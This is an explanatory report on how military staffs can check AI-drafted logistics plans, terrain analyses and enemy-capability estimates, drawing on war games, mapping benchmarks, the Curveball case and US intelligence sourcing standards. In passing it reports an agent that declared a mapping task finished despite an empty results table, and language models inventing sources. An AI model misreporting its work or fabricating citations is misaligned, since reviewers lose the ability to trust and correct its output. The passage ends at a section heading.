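The US military compared logistics planning with and without generative AI in March 2024. The test was part of GIDE 9, the ninth of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, which the Pentagon's AI office was running about every 90 days. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who directed the series, described the test a week later at a public event transcribed in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024). Logistics staff from several major US commands had a short time to recommend how to move supplies from one place to another. Some had an AI tool that displayed its sources so that they could check for invented information, and the others worked without it.

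Strohmeyer called the test single-blind. According to the news site Breaking Defense, this meant that the people who assessed the plans didn't know which teams had used the AI. Most military demonstrations of AI have had a weaker design. However, Strohmeyer gave no scores, times or error counts. He said only that generative AI was "proving to have a lot of value" for certain uses and was neither a panacea nor a Pandora's box. His team was still going through the feedback.

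Even the scores could have shown only whether officers with the AI wrote better plans, not how many of the AI's errors they caught. To measure that, the assessors would also have needed to count the errors in the AI's output before anyone corrected it. The models of early 2024 were also much weaker than current ones, so the result would now be mainly of historical interest.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) gives a more detailed example of a failed check, from a war game in July 2025. A team at the US Army War College used Donovan, the system that had guessed at movement times in the earlier game described by Wilcox and Pfaff. Donovan recommended a plan that looked valid but ignored resource limits, and the team built on it for 30 minutes before noticing. Even then, one member defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because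 of the delay.

The team could have found this error by comparing what the plan needed with what the force had, which is the same subtraction as in the fuel example. Wilcox and Metcalf think the early recommendation anchored the team's thinking. The effort account from the maze experiments also fits, since accepting a finished plan takes much less work than listing its requirements. We can't distinguish the two explanations using one team in one game, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. The system ran on GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

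More recent accounts of AI in logistics contain many claims about speed but none about error rates. Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* covers prototypes of a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, which several large commands are due to keep testing until at least March 2027. Lieutenant Colonel James Toomey of US Northern Command says the AI can assess a scenario such as the loss of a port in seconds, while a group with a spreadsheet would need days or weeks. He also expects it to judge plans more objectively than the people who wrote them. Neither claim shows how often its recommendations are wrong. If the group would spend most of that time finding out what each port and railway can handle, the AI may be fast because it takes those inputs as given.

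Aguirre (2026) argues in *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics*, an article in the Army's logistics magazine, that AI demand forecasts will let the Army deliver supplies just in time and keep smaller stockpiles, but reports no tests of the forecasts. Smaller stockpiles would also make errors more harmful. If a forecast is 30% too low, a battalion with three days of fuel in reserve can keep operating, but one that gets each day's fuel on the day it needs it would have to stop. Under the cost formula, a higher loss from errors makes checking more worthwhile, so some of the time that AI saves on forecasting would have to go into checking the forecasts.

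The National Training Center would be a good place to measure error rates. Brigades there already file LOGSTATs and forecast their fuel use, so trainers could compare a model's forecast with the fuel each battalion used. They could also plant a wrong vehicle count or an outdated rate in some drafts and count how many of the errors the staff found.

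## Checking terrain analysis with and without map data

The battalion's fuel estimate depended mostly on how long its vehicles would drive cross-country, which varies with the terrain. Engineers and intelligence officers estimate where vehicles can drive, how fast they can move, and what the enemy could see and shoot along the way. A language model can write a fluent paragraph about these things even if it was given no map data. A reviewer who has map data can check much of that paragraph in minutes, while a reviewer without it can only judge whether the paragraph sounds right.

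### What a terrain estimate claims

The US Army describes ground under five headings, which soldiers remember as OAKOC.

| Heading | What the staff estimates | Main data |
|---|---|---|
| Observation and fields of fire | What people can see from a place, and what their weapons can hit | Elevation, trees, buildings, weather |
| Avenues of approach | Which routes a force of a given size can take | Slope, soil, roads, bridges |
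| Key terrain | Which places give a marked advantage to whoever holds them | All the other rows, plus the plan |
| Obstacles | What stops, slows or diverts a force | Rivers, slope, soil, reports of mines |
| Cover and concealment | Where troops are safe from fire, and where the enemy can't see them | Elevation, trees, buildings |

Most terrain analysis starts from an elevation grid, which gives the height of the ground at regular intervals. Software compares the heights of nearby cells to get the slope. Engineers combine the slope with soil type, recent rain and the spacing of trees, and mark each area as easy, slow or nearly impossible for a given type of vehicle. Connected passable areas form the avenues of approach, though one weak bridge can rule out a route for tanks.

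Park, Shim and Kim (2026) warn in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that imprecise battlefield analysis leads to worse predictions of what the enemy will do, and then to plans that fail.

Grid spacing also affects the calculated slope. Suppose a riverbank rises 6 metres over 12 metres, a 50% slope. On a grid with 30-metre cells, software that compares the cells on either side of the bank measures the same rise over 60 metres and calculates a slope of 10%. A truck driver relying on that figure would find the bank much steeper than expected.

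### Four claims and what it takes to check them

Suppose a model drafts four sentences about a valley:

- "An observer on Hill 240 can see the bridge."
- "The slope west of the village is 20%, so loaded trucks can climb it."
- "The bridge can carry tanks."
- "The ridge is decisive."

The times below are rough guesses for a trained analyst who already has the data loaded.

| Claim | Data | Tool | Time |
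|---|---|---|---|
| Line of sight | Elevation, heights of trees and buildings, heights of observer and target | Line-of-sight function in a map system | Under a minute |
| Slope | Elevation on a fine enough grid | Slope function, or contour lines on a paper map | Seconds, or a few minutes on paper |
| Bridge's load limit | The bridge's rating and its date, and the tanks' weight | Bridge database, or an engineer's inspection | Minutes with a current rating, otherwise hours or more |
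| Decisive ridge | Sightlines, routes, weapon ranges and the plan | Map system and an experienced officer | Half an hour or more, perhaps without agreement |

In *GISAgentBench*, Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents mapping tasks that took about 12 operations on average. The median computing time per task, excluding the time the model itself took, was between 52 and 72 seconds, depending on the model. Computing a single line of sight should take much less.

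#### The line of sight

Suppose the observer's eyes are 242 metres above sea level, the top of a vehicle on the bridge is at 202 metres, and the two are 2 kilometres apart. The straight line between them drops 2 metres for every 100 metres, so it is 212 metres above sea level at a point 1.5 kilometres from the hill. If the ground there is at 208 metres, the line clears it and the observer can see the vehicle. But 10-metre trees on that ground would reach 218 metres and block the view of the bridge.

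The model's rationale might be that Hill 240 stands 40 metres above the bridge and overlooks the valley. That is true whether or not trees block the view, so a reader who accepts the rationale still doesn't know whether the observer on the hill can see the bridge.

A map system can get this wrong too. Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *GeoHeight-Bench*, distinguish terrain models, which record the bare ground, from surface models, which include what stands on it. *Who sees the sea?* (2026) calculates sea views from buildings on Spain's Costa del Sol. It uses a fine grid that includes buildings for the first 2 kilometres and a coarser grid of the bare ground out to 30 kilometres. It leaves out trees, which may be reasonable for apartments on a dry coast, but the same settings would give the wrong answer for Hill 240.

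#### The slope and the bridge

A reviewer with only a paper map can check the slope by counting contour lines. If the ground rises by five 20-metre contour intervals over 500 metres, the slope is 20%. This skill may be getting more valuable. *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army is putting new emphasis on maps and compasses in case GPS and radio fail.

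Engineers give the bridge a class number based on its span, materials and condition, and every military vehicle has one too. A vehicle can normally cross if its number is no higher than the bridge's. The check is therefore trivial if the bridge has been rated recently and slow otherwise. A rationale might include the fact that heavy trucks use the bridge every day. This is sensible evidence, but a loaded civilian truck might weigh 40 tons, while an Abrams tank weighs about 70.

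#### The ridge

In Army usage, terrain is decisive only if the force has to hold it to accomplish its mission. An officer can therefore test a claim that a ridge overlooking a road is decisive by looking for a plan that works without holding the ridge. A map system can help by showing whether another hill overlooks the same road or a covered route leads around the ridge. If the officer finds a workable plan, the claim is false. If nobody finds one in half an hour, the claim might be true, or tired staff might have missed a plan that works.

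#### Where the AI saves work

Checking a line of sight takes little work, but the reviewer runs the same query that an analyst would have run. The ratio of checking effort to task effort is therefore about 1, and the AI has saved no work on that claim.

The ratio is much lower for the result of a search. An analyst might need an hour to find a route for 60 vehicles across broken ground. A reviewer can check a proposed route in a minute or two by drawing it over the obstacle map and looking for places where it crosses something impassable. This is nearly the same task as in the maze experiments, and explanations that highlight the route should help for the same reason. To check that the route is the *best* one, the reviewer would also need to see the alternatives, as with Fok and Weld's maze with three exits.

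### A speed that the draft does not mention

Suppose the draft also contains this sentence: "The battalion will reach the river crossing 72 minutes after it sets off." The route is 24 kilometres long, and the model assumed a speed of 20 kilometres an hour:

24 ÷ 20 = 1.2 hours = 72 minutes

If the tracks are muddy and the vehicles average 12 kilometres an hour, the result is different:

24 ÷ 12 = 2 hours = 120 minutes

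Because the speed is unstated, the 48-minute error is hard to see. If the artillery starts laying smoke at minute 72 to hide the crossing, it may run out of smoke before the battalion arrives. Three planners from an Army brigade report in a Modern War Institute article that some of the AI's time-distance calculations during an exercise were off by a similar amount, 30 to 60 minutes. They don't give the cause, though a wrong speed would be enough to produce errors that large.

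A reviewer with a map system can measure the route, divide 24 kilometres by 1.2 hours and find the assumed speed in about a minute. The draft's sentence alone gives a reviewer neither the distance nor the speed. If it had given both, an officer who knew about the mud would have seen the problem at once.

The correct answer may be between 72 and 120 minutes. If 14 kilometres of the route are good road and 10 are muddy track, the journey takes 42 + 50 = 92 minutes. The draft should also make clear whether the time is for the first vehicle or the last. The battalion in the fuel example has 60 vehicles, which would form a column about 3 kilometres long if they drove 50 metres apart. At 12 kilometres an hour, the last vehicle would arrive 15 minutes after the first.

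The delay also affects the fuel estimate. At that battalion's rates, 48 minutes of cross-country driving burns about 1,300 gallons more than 48 minutes of idling, so a logistics officer who copied the travel time from this draft would also copy the error.

### Whether language models understand terrain

Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, told reporters on June 25, 2026 that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and so aren't good for developing courses of action. The Army published the transcript as *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026). Bell's brigade had used language models in an April exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, to help the staff analyse its mission, look for weaknesses in its plans and write orders.

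The exercise doesn't seem to have tested whether AI tools are suited to tactical planning, although Breaking Defense's headline, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, reads like the result of a trial. The three planners, who belong to the same brigade, write that their plans officer developed courses of action by hand at a map with the commander and the operations officer, without asking the AI for any. They call this the correct use of AI and not a failure to integrate it, because the work requires judgement about the ground, the enemy and acceptable risk. Bell may have had earlier attempts in mind.

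#### Spatial puzzles and map reading

Newer tests suggest that Bell's statement is too sweeping for the best models but about right for many others. In *SpaceAct* (2026), ten models tried to solve three-dimensional puzzles by acting and observing the results. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% of them and GPT-6 Astra solved 84%, though both models are probably newer than anything the brigade used in April. The seven lowest-scoring models solved only 26% on average, so a staff can't assume that the model it has been given is good at this.

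Analyzing avenues of approach requires working out how places connect, and even the best models have trouble with this. *MindTopo* (2026) tests whether models can tell which things are joined, separated or enclosed. On the easy level, GPT-6 Astra scored 76% on reasoning and 82% on planning, while people scored 94% and nearly 100%. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), problems about connections, routes and constrained paths were the hardest type for seven of ten commercial models, which averaged 39.5% on them compared with 62.8% on physical problems.

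Models also do poorly on maps, which is more direct evidence than these puzzles, since someone who is bad at puzzles might still read a map well. *FRIEDA* (2025) asks questions that require several steps of map reading. The best models of 2025 scored 38%, and people scored 85%. *Chartography* (2026), made by Surge AI, covers charts that professionals use, and Surge AI lists estimating values between contour lines among the skills involved. The best model passed 45% of the trials, but Surge AI had screened the tasks for difficulty against leading models, so the score partly reflects the choice of tasks.

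An image or map sometimes lacks the information needed to answer a terrain question. Hu and colleagues found that models still mostly can't work out slopes from overhead photographs, but also noted that the shadows and texture in a single photograph don't determine the height of the ground. In *Large Multi-modal Model Cartographic Map Comprehension for Textual Locality Georeferencing* (2025), a model couldn't find a "low point in ridge" on a map that had no contour lines, and Bell couldn't have found it on that map either.

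#### Memory compared with map data

A model that can query a map system doesn't need to work out the shape of a valley itself. *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by testing the same Gemini models with and without Google's specialised mapping tools and data. Without them, the models either answered from memory or used web search, Google Maps and a calculator-like coding tool. The ranges in each column cover two Gemini models and two setups.

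| Test | Score without mapping tools | Score with mapping tools |
|---|---|---|
| 44 questions with one numerical answer | 13–20 | 85–88 |
| 220 fill-in-the-blank questions | 37–41 | 82–86 |
| 76 open-ended problems | 0–3 | 48–63 |

Google built the system and wrote the second and third tests. It designed the second around the system's tools. The third gives credit only for analysis of retrieved data, so a model with no tools was bound to score zero. The first test is the fairest because it came from outside the project. Among the tests with definite answers, it shows the largest gap between the two columns, and web search narrowed that gap very little.

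A fourth test shows how a model can seem better at terrain analysis than it is. It has 140 yes-or-no questions taken from NASA articles, and the models scored 87 to 94 with no map data. Slonim and colleagues conclude that models can now answer from the published text without doing any analysis. A staff that tries out a drafting model on a well-known training area might overestimate it for the same reason. *GPSBench* (2026) found that models can locate places roughly but not precisely, and *LimoBench* (2026) notes that they recall facts less well about places that people rarely write about, which include many places where an army might fight.

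#### Errors that remain with map data

Map tools don't guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85 on Google's numerical questions when it had Google's tools. Pothuri and colleagues gave the same model general-purpose mapping tools and 63 tasks about terrain and water flow, and it fully solved 19% of them. The six models they tested fully solved between 10% and 29%.

Their scoring was strict: the whole output file had to match the reference within a small tolerance. Many terrain results fell just outside it, but a truck that can climb a 20% slope can usually climb one of 21%. The causes of failure across all task types are worrying, though. In 28% of failed attempts the model left out a necessary step, and in 18% it did the steps in the wrong order, most often by calculating the slope before changing the grid spacing. A calculation done in that order can finish without an error message.

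A reviewer can find these mistakes only by looking at what the model did. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), agents using the mapping program QGIS fully succeeded in 13 of 66 attempts. In 11 of those 13, they wrote a script instead of clicking through menus, and a reviewer can read and rerun a script. One agent declared a task finished although its table of statistics was empty, which a reviewer would have noticed on opening the file.

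The reviewer should check the settings closely. *GeoAgentBench* (2026) describes the choice of settings as the main factor in whether an agent's mapping operations succeed. For Hill 240, this means checking the observer's height and whether the model included the trees. Rerunning the query with the same wrong settings would only repeat the error.

### Old data and what only reconnaissance can settle

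A model's memory of a place is always out of date because it comes from text written before the model's training. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) therefore recommends live data over memory. But databases go out of date too. Four of the 44 answers in the numerical test were right when written, but Slonim and colleagues had to correct them because suppliers had reprocessed satellite images or, in one case, someone had redrawn the boundary of a protected area.

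The age of the data matters more for some claims than for others. A hill will probably be as high this year as last year, but an observer who can see the bridge in January may not see it in June, when the trees have leaves. Heavy rain can turn a firm track into mud overnight. An entry in the bridge database, like the morning fuel count, shows only what was true on its date, and a bomb may since have destroyed a bridge that was in excellent condition at its last inspection.

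Some terrain data has to be collected on site. *RO-LiDAR GeoQuickView* (2026), which covers laser measurements of the ground in Romania, explains that they help show slopes, ravines and access routes under forest, but that a full analysis of the forest also needs measurements of the trees and field work. An officer who wants to know whether tanks can drive between the trunks also needs more than the ground measurements. Mines, fresh craters and felled trees across a road won't be in any database on the day the enemy puts them there.

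Reconnaissance can settle many of these questions, but it takes hours and puts people at risk. In the April exercise, Bell's brigade sent scouts 7 to 15 kilometres ahead of its infantry companies and used drones to look ahead. A drone can show that a bridge is still standing, but usually not that it will hold a 70-ton tank. To check that, an engineer may have to measure the beams, possibly within range of the enemy. The scouts may also reveal to the enemy where the brigade plans to cross.

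Map data helps the staff decide where to take that risk. If it shows three bridges that could carry tanks, losing one may not matter much, but if it shows only one, the staff should probably send someone to look at it. For the movement estimate, the map can show that 10 kilometres of the route are unpaved, but only someone who has driven the track since the rain can tell the staff whether 20 kilometres an hour is realistic.

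## Checking enemy-capability estimates when sources are restricted

A brigade staff can send scouts to measure a bridge, but it can't send anyone to count the working vehicles in an enemy tank park. Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, describes intelligence as delegation, in which decision-makers leave observation and some of the interpretation to people who recruit sources, take satellite photographs and intercept messages. An officer who reviews an AI-drafted estimate of enemy capability therefore has to check it mostly against other people's reports, and secrecy rules often bar the officer from seeing them.

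### What an enemy estimate contains

An intelligence section's estimate usually covers:

- which enemy units are in the area, and where they are
- how many soldiers and vehicles each unit has left
- what equipment they use
- how ready they are, including whether the vehicles run and have fuel and ammunition
- their doctrine, which is how they normally fight
- the course of action the enemy will most likely choose, and the one that would be most dangerous

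Most of these items describe the present, so someone close enough could find the answer. The last one is about choices the enemy commander may not have made yet.

The reports behind an estimate vary a lot in quality. A satellite image can show 30 tanks, but it can't show whether the engines start, and some of the tanks may be decoys. A prisoner may know their own company well but repeat rumours about the rest of the battalion. Many US and NATO reports therefore carry a two-part rating, with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. A rating of F6 means that nobody could judge either one. A language model that condenses ten reports into one paragraph can easily give an F6 report as much weight as an A1, and readers can't tell from the paragraph that this has happened.

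### Tracing one claim to its evidence

Suppose a model drafts this sentence: "The enemy can commit two battalions within 12 hours." Its rationale is that the battalions are close to the front, well supplied and practised at moving quickly. It allows five hours to prepare, two hours to form up for the attack, and a drive of 60 kilometres at 12 kilometres an hour:

5 + (60 ÷ 12) + 2 = 12 hours

The table traces each part of this invented claim to its source.

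| Part of the claim | Evidence | What happens when the reviewer tries to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The drive takes five hours | A map and an assumed speed | The reviewer can check it in minutes |
| Two battalions are in a forest 60 kilometres away | Yesterday's satellite image | The reviewer has no clearance, or no need to know |
| Most of their tanks run | Intercepted radio messages | The report is on another network |
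| They have enough fuel | An ally's interview with a defector | The reviewer has a summary but not the full interview |
| They can set off five hours after an order | Two exercises last year | The reviewer can read the reports, but they don't settle how fast the battalions would move this time |

A clearance lets someone see material up to a certain level, such as secret, but they also need a reason to see a particular report ("need to know"). A logistics officer with the right clearance may still not be allowed to see the image, and asking for access could take longer than the staff has.

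A reviewer with every necessary permission may still be unable to check the radio messages on site. The US military keeps secret and top-secret material on separate networks, and a headquarters in the field may have no top-secret terminal nearby. The reviewer would then have to travel to a terminal or call someone who has one.

The summary of the defector's interview might contain only the sentence "The units have fuel for several days." The full interview might show that the defector left three weeks ago, or heard about the fuel from a cousin. The reviewer can usefully confirm that the draft matches the summary, but a match only shows that the model copied the sentence correctly.

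These parts matter as much as the one the reviewer can check. If the battalions need only two hours to prepare, they can attack after nine hours instead of 12. If each has 30 tanks but half don't run, the two battalions the enemy can commit have a combined strength of about one.

### Citations that the reviewer cannot open

A drafting model could attach a report number to each part of a claim about enemy capabilities, which would make the draft look much better sourced. But the claim would be just as hard to check as before for a reviewer who can't open the reports.

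In the worked example for the cost formula, a check that found 90% of errors was worth doing if it took no more than 43.2 minutes. A reviewer who can't see the source finds none of the errors in it, so the limit is zero. If the reviewer catches one error in ten by noticing something implausible, the limit is 4.8 minutes. Even that is too high, because the formula assumes that the reviewer could redo the work, which also requires the source.

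A citation might even increase overreliance. The sources that reduced it in Kim and colleagues' experiment were links people could open. A report number that nobody in the room can look up might reassure people without giving them a chance to find mistakes.

A cited report may not exist. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from an Air Force intelligence office, warns that a language model may invent its sources. A reviewer would normally discover this by trying to open the source, but a reviewer without access can't tell an invented report from a restricted one.

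Still, the report number is useful to a colleague who has access. The reviewer can also learn a few things from the number alone, such as how old the report is, or that three apparently separate citations all refer to the same report.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them. Both claims were wrong. The *Case Study* from the WMD Commission, a later presidential inquiry, traces virtually all the information about the mobile facilities to one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

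Germany's intelligence service controlled the source Curveball and passed its interviews with him to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The Germans refused to give the Americans direct access to him, saying he would not speak to them.

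The DIA's human-intelligence service didn't try to find out whether Curveball was truthful. One of its officials told the WMD Commission that the service was only a "conduit" and that checking was the analysts' job. But the analysts had only the reports, so they could judge only whether the story was consistent, technically plausible and credible for someone in the position Curveball claimed to hold. They decided that it was. A reviewer who has a rationale but no source can do little more than this, and a careful liar can pass all three tests.

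A Defense Department officer working with the CIA met Curveball once, in May 2000. The Germans had said that Curveball didn't speak English, but the officer found that his English was excellent. Curveball also seemed to have a hangover. CIA analysts heard about these and later concerns, but the agency didn't share its operational reports on Curveball with analysts elsewhere. Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used Curveball's claims at the United Nations in February 2003, never learned of the doubts. The CIA didn't formally declare the reporting fabricated and recall it until May 2004.

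#### How the doubts disappeared

The wording of the claim became firmer from one intelligence product to the next. A December 2000 report attributed it to "credible reporting from a single source" and added that the agencies couldn't confirm it. An October 2001 report judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three biological agents. By September 2002 the CIA's director was telling senators "we know" about the mobile units. A reader who saw only the last version could not tell that the claim still depended mainly on one person.

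The agencies believed that three other sources supported Curveball, with one report each. One took back the claim in October 2003. Another came from an Iraqi exile group, and the DIA had issued a notice in May 2002 that this source was a fabricator. But the DIA didn't recall the source's report, and analysts began using the report again that July. A drafting model that searches a database would also use the report if the database held it without a link to the notice, and would do so faster and in more documents. But software could also flag every draft that cites a recalled report, which nobody could easily do by hand in 2002.

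Secrecy explains only part of the failure. Before the estimate, analysts had satellite images showing a wall across the path that Curveball said the mobile trailers used. They set the contradiction aside and speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites. Better access would not have helped much if they had treated everything they found as support for what they already believed.

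The commission criticised the agencies for failing to make clear how little evidence they had, but did not blame them for suspecting Iraq, which had hidden weapons programmes before. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2004) concluded that the agencies had relied too much on defectors and foreign governments, without direct access to many of the sources. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*, the committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, acknowledged that Congress might not have authorised the war if it had received correct information.

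The case is the best-documented example of readers acting on a conclusion when they couldn't test the source. However, it involved no AI and unfolded over years, while a brigade staff has only hours.

### What the US sourcing standards require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued its first analytic standards in 2007. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* lists June 2023 as the date the standards were last approved. The two directives that matter most for checking a draft are ICD 203, which covers how analysts reason and express uncertainty, and ICD 206, which covers how they cite sources.

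#### Likelihood and confidence

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of ICD 203, tells analysts to use one of two sets of words for probability.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
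| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen, and confidence depends on how strong the basis for that judgement is. An analyst might think an attack is 70% likely after watching the enemy for months, or because of one report from a stranger. The likelihood is the same, but the analyst should have much more confidence in the first judgement. To keep readers from confusing the two, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The directive gives percentages for likelihood but none for confidence, so two sections could mean different things by "moderate confidence".

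Analysts must also separate reported information from assumptions and judgements, and explain what would change if a key assumption turned out to be wrong. They should consider alternatives and mention signs that would change their minds. A model that followed these rules might write:

- "It is likely that the enemy could commit two battalions within 12 hours of an order."
- "We have low confidence in this judgement, because our information on their fuel comes from one defector whom we cannot question."
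- "We assume that they need five hours to prepare, as in last year's exercises. If they need two, they could attack after nine hours."

This version is no easier to verify than the original, but a commander who reads it knows where it could be wrong.

It also lets the reviewer make one check without secret reports. Suppose the claim depends on four things (the battalions' location, working tanks, fuel and preparation time) and the staff rate each one "very likely", at 90%. If the four are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the conclusion is only "likely". At 80% each, the probability is about 41%, which counts as "unlikely". If the staff rate all the parts and the conclusion "very likely", they have probably made a mistake, though the parts may be related. For example, a battalion with plenty of fuel may also be better at keeping its tanks running.

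#### Citations

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or ICD 206, requires a numbered endnote whenever a judgement depends on a source. The endnote must show who produced the report, when they produced it, and how to find it. Analysts should cite the most original source suitable for analysis. A model that takes a claim about tanks from last week's assessment should therefore cite the intercept the claim came from, if the model can find it.

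Analysts also have to describe factors that affect a source's quality, such as its age, access, motives and possible deception. ODNI strongly encourages, but doesn't require, a statement about the sources as a whole, including which ones matter most and whether they support each other. In 2002, such a statement could have shown readers that the claims about mobile facilities depended mainly on one defector, though not that the defector was lying.

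When a crisis or a unit-level operation leaves no time for full sourcing, analysts can issue the product first and add the remaining sourcing within 30 days. By then, it will already be clear whether the two battalions attacked. This exception makes sense for human analysts who have to write endnotes by hand, but less sense for software that could record which reports it used while drafting.

ICD 206 covers only the types of product that intelligence agencies designate, which probably excludes many estimates that a brigade writes for its own commander. A staff could still require its drafting model to follow the same rules.

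### Cleared reviewers, source descriptions and releasable summaries

The simplest remedy is to have someone with access check the restricted parts, such as an officer in the intelligence section or a member of an independent review cell. A reviewer without access can send that person a narrow question, such as "Does anyone in the intercept say that most of the tanks run, and how old is the intercept?" That person can often answer without revealing the collection method.

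Everyone else then has to trust the colleague's answer. The few people with access to the most sensitive reports may have to check drafts for several staffs at once. They may also lack access to what they need for the check. CIA analysts knew more about Curveball's behaviour than the DIA seems to have passed on, but they couldn't question him.

A source description requires less of other people's time. "A defector with indirect access, who left three weeks ago" gives the reviewer reason to doubt the claim about fuel without revealing the source's name. But the description's accuracy depends on what its writer knows about the source. In 2000, an honest description of Curveball, whose claims turned out to be false, would probably have called him a chemical engineer with first-hand knowledge.

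Language models add another risk because they paraphrase. One summary could change a source's description from "of undetermined reliability" to "unconfirmed", and the next could omit it. ODNI requires analysts to take descriptions of intelligence sources from the original reports and to explain any substantial change. A staff could make this rule easier to enforce by having software copy the description word for word, so that anyone with access to the original report could compare the two texts in seconds.

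Agencies can also write a version of a report for readers with lower clearances, often placed below a dividing line known as a tearline. ODNI's *ICD 208* calls for guidance on describing sources at several levels of classification so that more people can use the analysis. But the details that would let a reader test a report are often the ones that would expose the source. If a releasable summary included a guard's count of 22 working tanks on Tuesday morning, the enemy might work out which guard made it. The summary will probably include only the claim that most of the tanks run, which a reader has little way to check.

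### Rules and networks for AI-drafted intelligence

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He expects AI tools to help analysts draft key judgements and to compare drafts with the agency's standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

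The second of these uses could help, mainly with checking form. Software can find a missing endnote or a sentence that states both a confidence level and a likelihood. It can't determine from the draft whether a defector was lying, so it would have passed a well-cited report based on Curveball.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive also known as ICD 505, keeps staff responsible for analysis that uses AI. Agencies must normally tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced what they receive. They must also keep AI outputs traceable to the input data as far as practicable, and design relevant tools so that analysts can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206. Federal News Network reports that a December 2024 standard covers how to cite generative models, along with commercial data and other open sources.

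One provision of ICD 505 could make checking harder. If an AI system could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output normally gets the highest classification of all that data. Suppose a model has access to secret and top-secret reports but drafts the sentence about two battalions from the secret ones alone. The sentence may still be classified top secret, and then most of the brigade's reviewers couldn't read it. Officials can assign a lower classification when their guidance supports it, but that takes time.

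These rules may also change. ICD 505 builds on a memorandum that the Biden administration issued in October 2024. In June 2026 President Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some of the previous administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*.

Keeping the model on a less sensitive network avoids the classification problem but leaves it with less evidence. Oliverio (2026) reports in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* that the version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is approved for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. An officer who uses it to draft an enemy estimate has to leave out the classified image, the intercept and probably the defector's account. The model can still describe how such battalions are usually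 organised and how quickly they move in theory. The result may read like a complete estimate, although it describes a typical battalion and not the two in the forest. The planned extension of the portal to classified networks would help, but a model on the secret network still couldn't use top-secret reports.

There is little evidence on how well people check these drafts, and no public study seems to have planted errors in AI-drafted intelligence and counted how many the analysts caught. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, an opinion article from June 2026, points out that an analyst may get an AI's findings in seconds and then wait hours or days for someone to validate the sources, but it gives no measurements. It also lists questions that Ellis considers open, including how to source AI-assisted analysis and how much confidence to place in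 it. Edmondson, in *Judgment Under Tempo*, argues that systems which reward speed and easy reading can gradually make restraint harder. That is plausible, especially for a reviewer choosing between a sentence with no caveats and one with three.

### Claims that nothing can settle before the fight

Even with full access to every report, nobody could verify some claims in advance. For example, nobody can confirm that the enemy will most likely counterattack at the bridge, because the enemy commander may not have decided yet or may later change the plan.

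Even the battle may not show whether the estimate was right. If two enemy battalions attack after 11 hours, the claim that they could do so within 12 hours was correct. If they don't attack, they may have been unable to, or their commander may have kept them in reserve. The staff may also have destroyed a bridge on the battalions' route because of the estimate, so nobody will find out how fast they would have arrived.

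A reviewer can at least ask what evidence would count against an estimate. Before the Iraq war, most US agencies believed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts treated this as a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that was almost impossible to disprove. If prompting a model yields no observation that would make its forecast less likely, the reviewer should give the forecast little weight.

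For the two battalions, useful signs might include fuel trucks arriving in the forest, engineers strengthening a bridge on the route, or crews removing camouflage. None of these would prove that an attack is coming, but a drone or patrol could look for each of them. The reviewer can then update the forecast during the night instead of arguing about it once in the afternoon.

A model's past forecasts are also evidence, but they accumulate slowly. If a model gives 20 independent events a 70% chance each, and that probability is accurate, about 14 should happen, but luck alone could easily produce anything from 10 to 18. A model that was right only half the time would average 10, so 20 forecasts are often too few to tell the two apart. Forecasts about one enemy in one season may also be a poor guide to the next.

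The staff can sometimes make the plan depend less on the enemy estimate. If the brigade needs 11 hours to cross a river and prepare its defences, whether the enemy can arrive in nine hours or 12 could decide the battle, and someone should try hard to get the restricted reports checked. If the brigade needs only six hours, the plan works with either estimate, and the reviewer can spend the time on something else.

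## Which staff products are cheaper to check than to write

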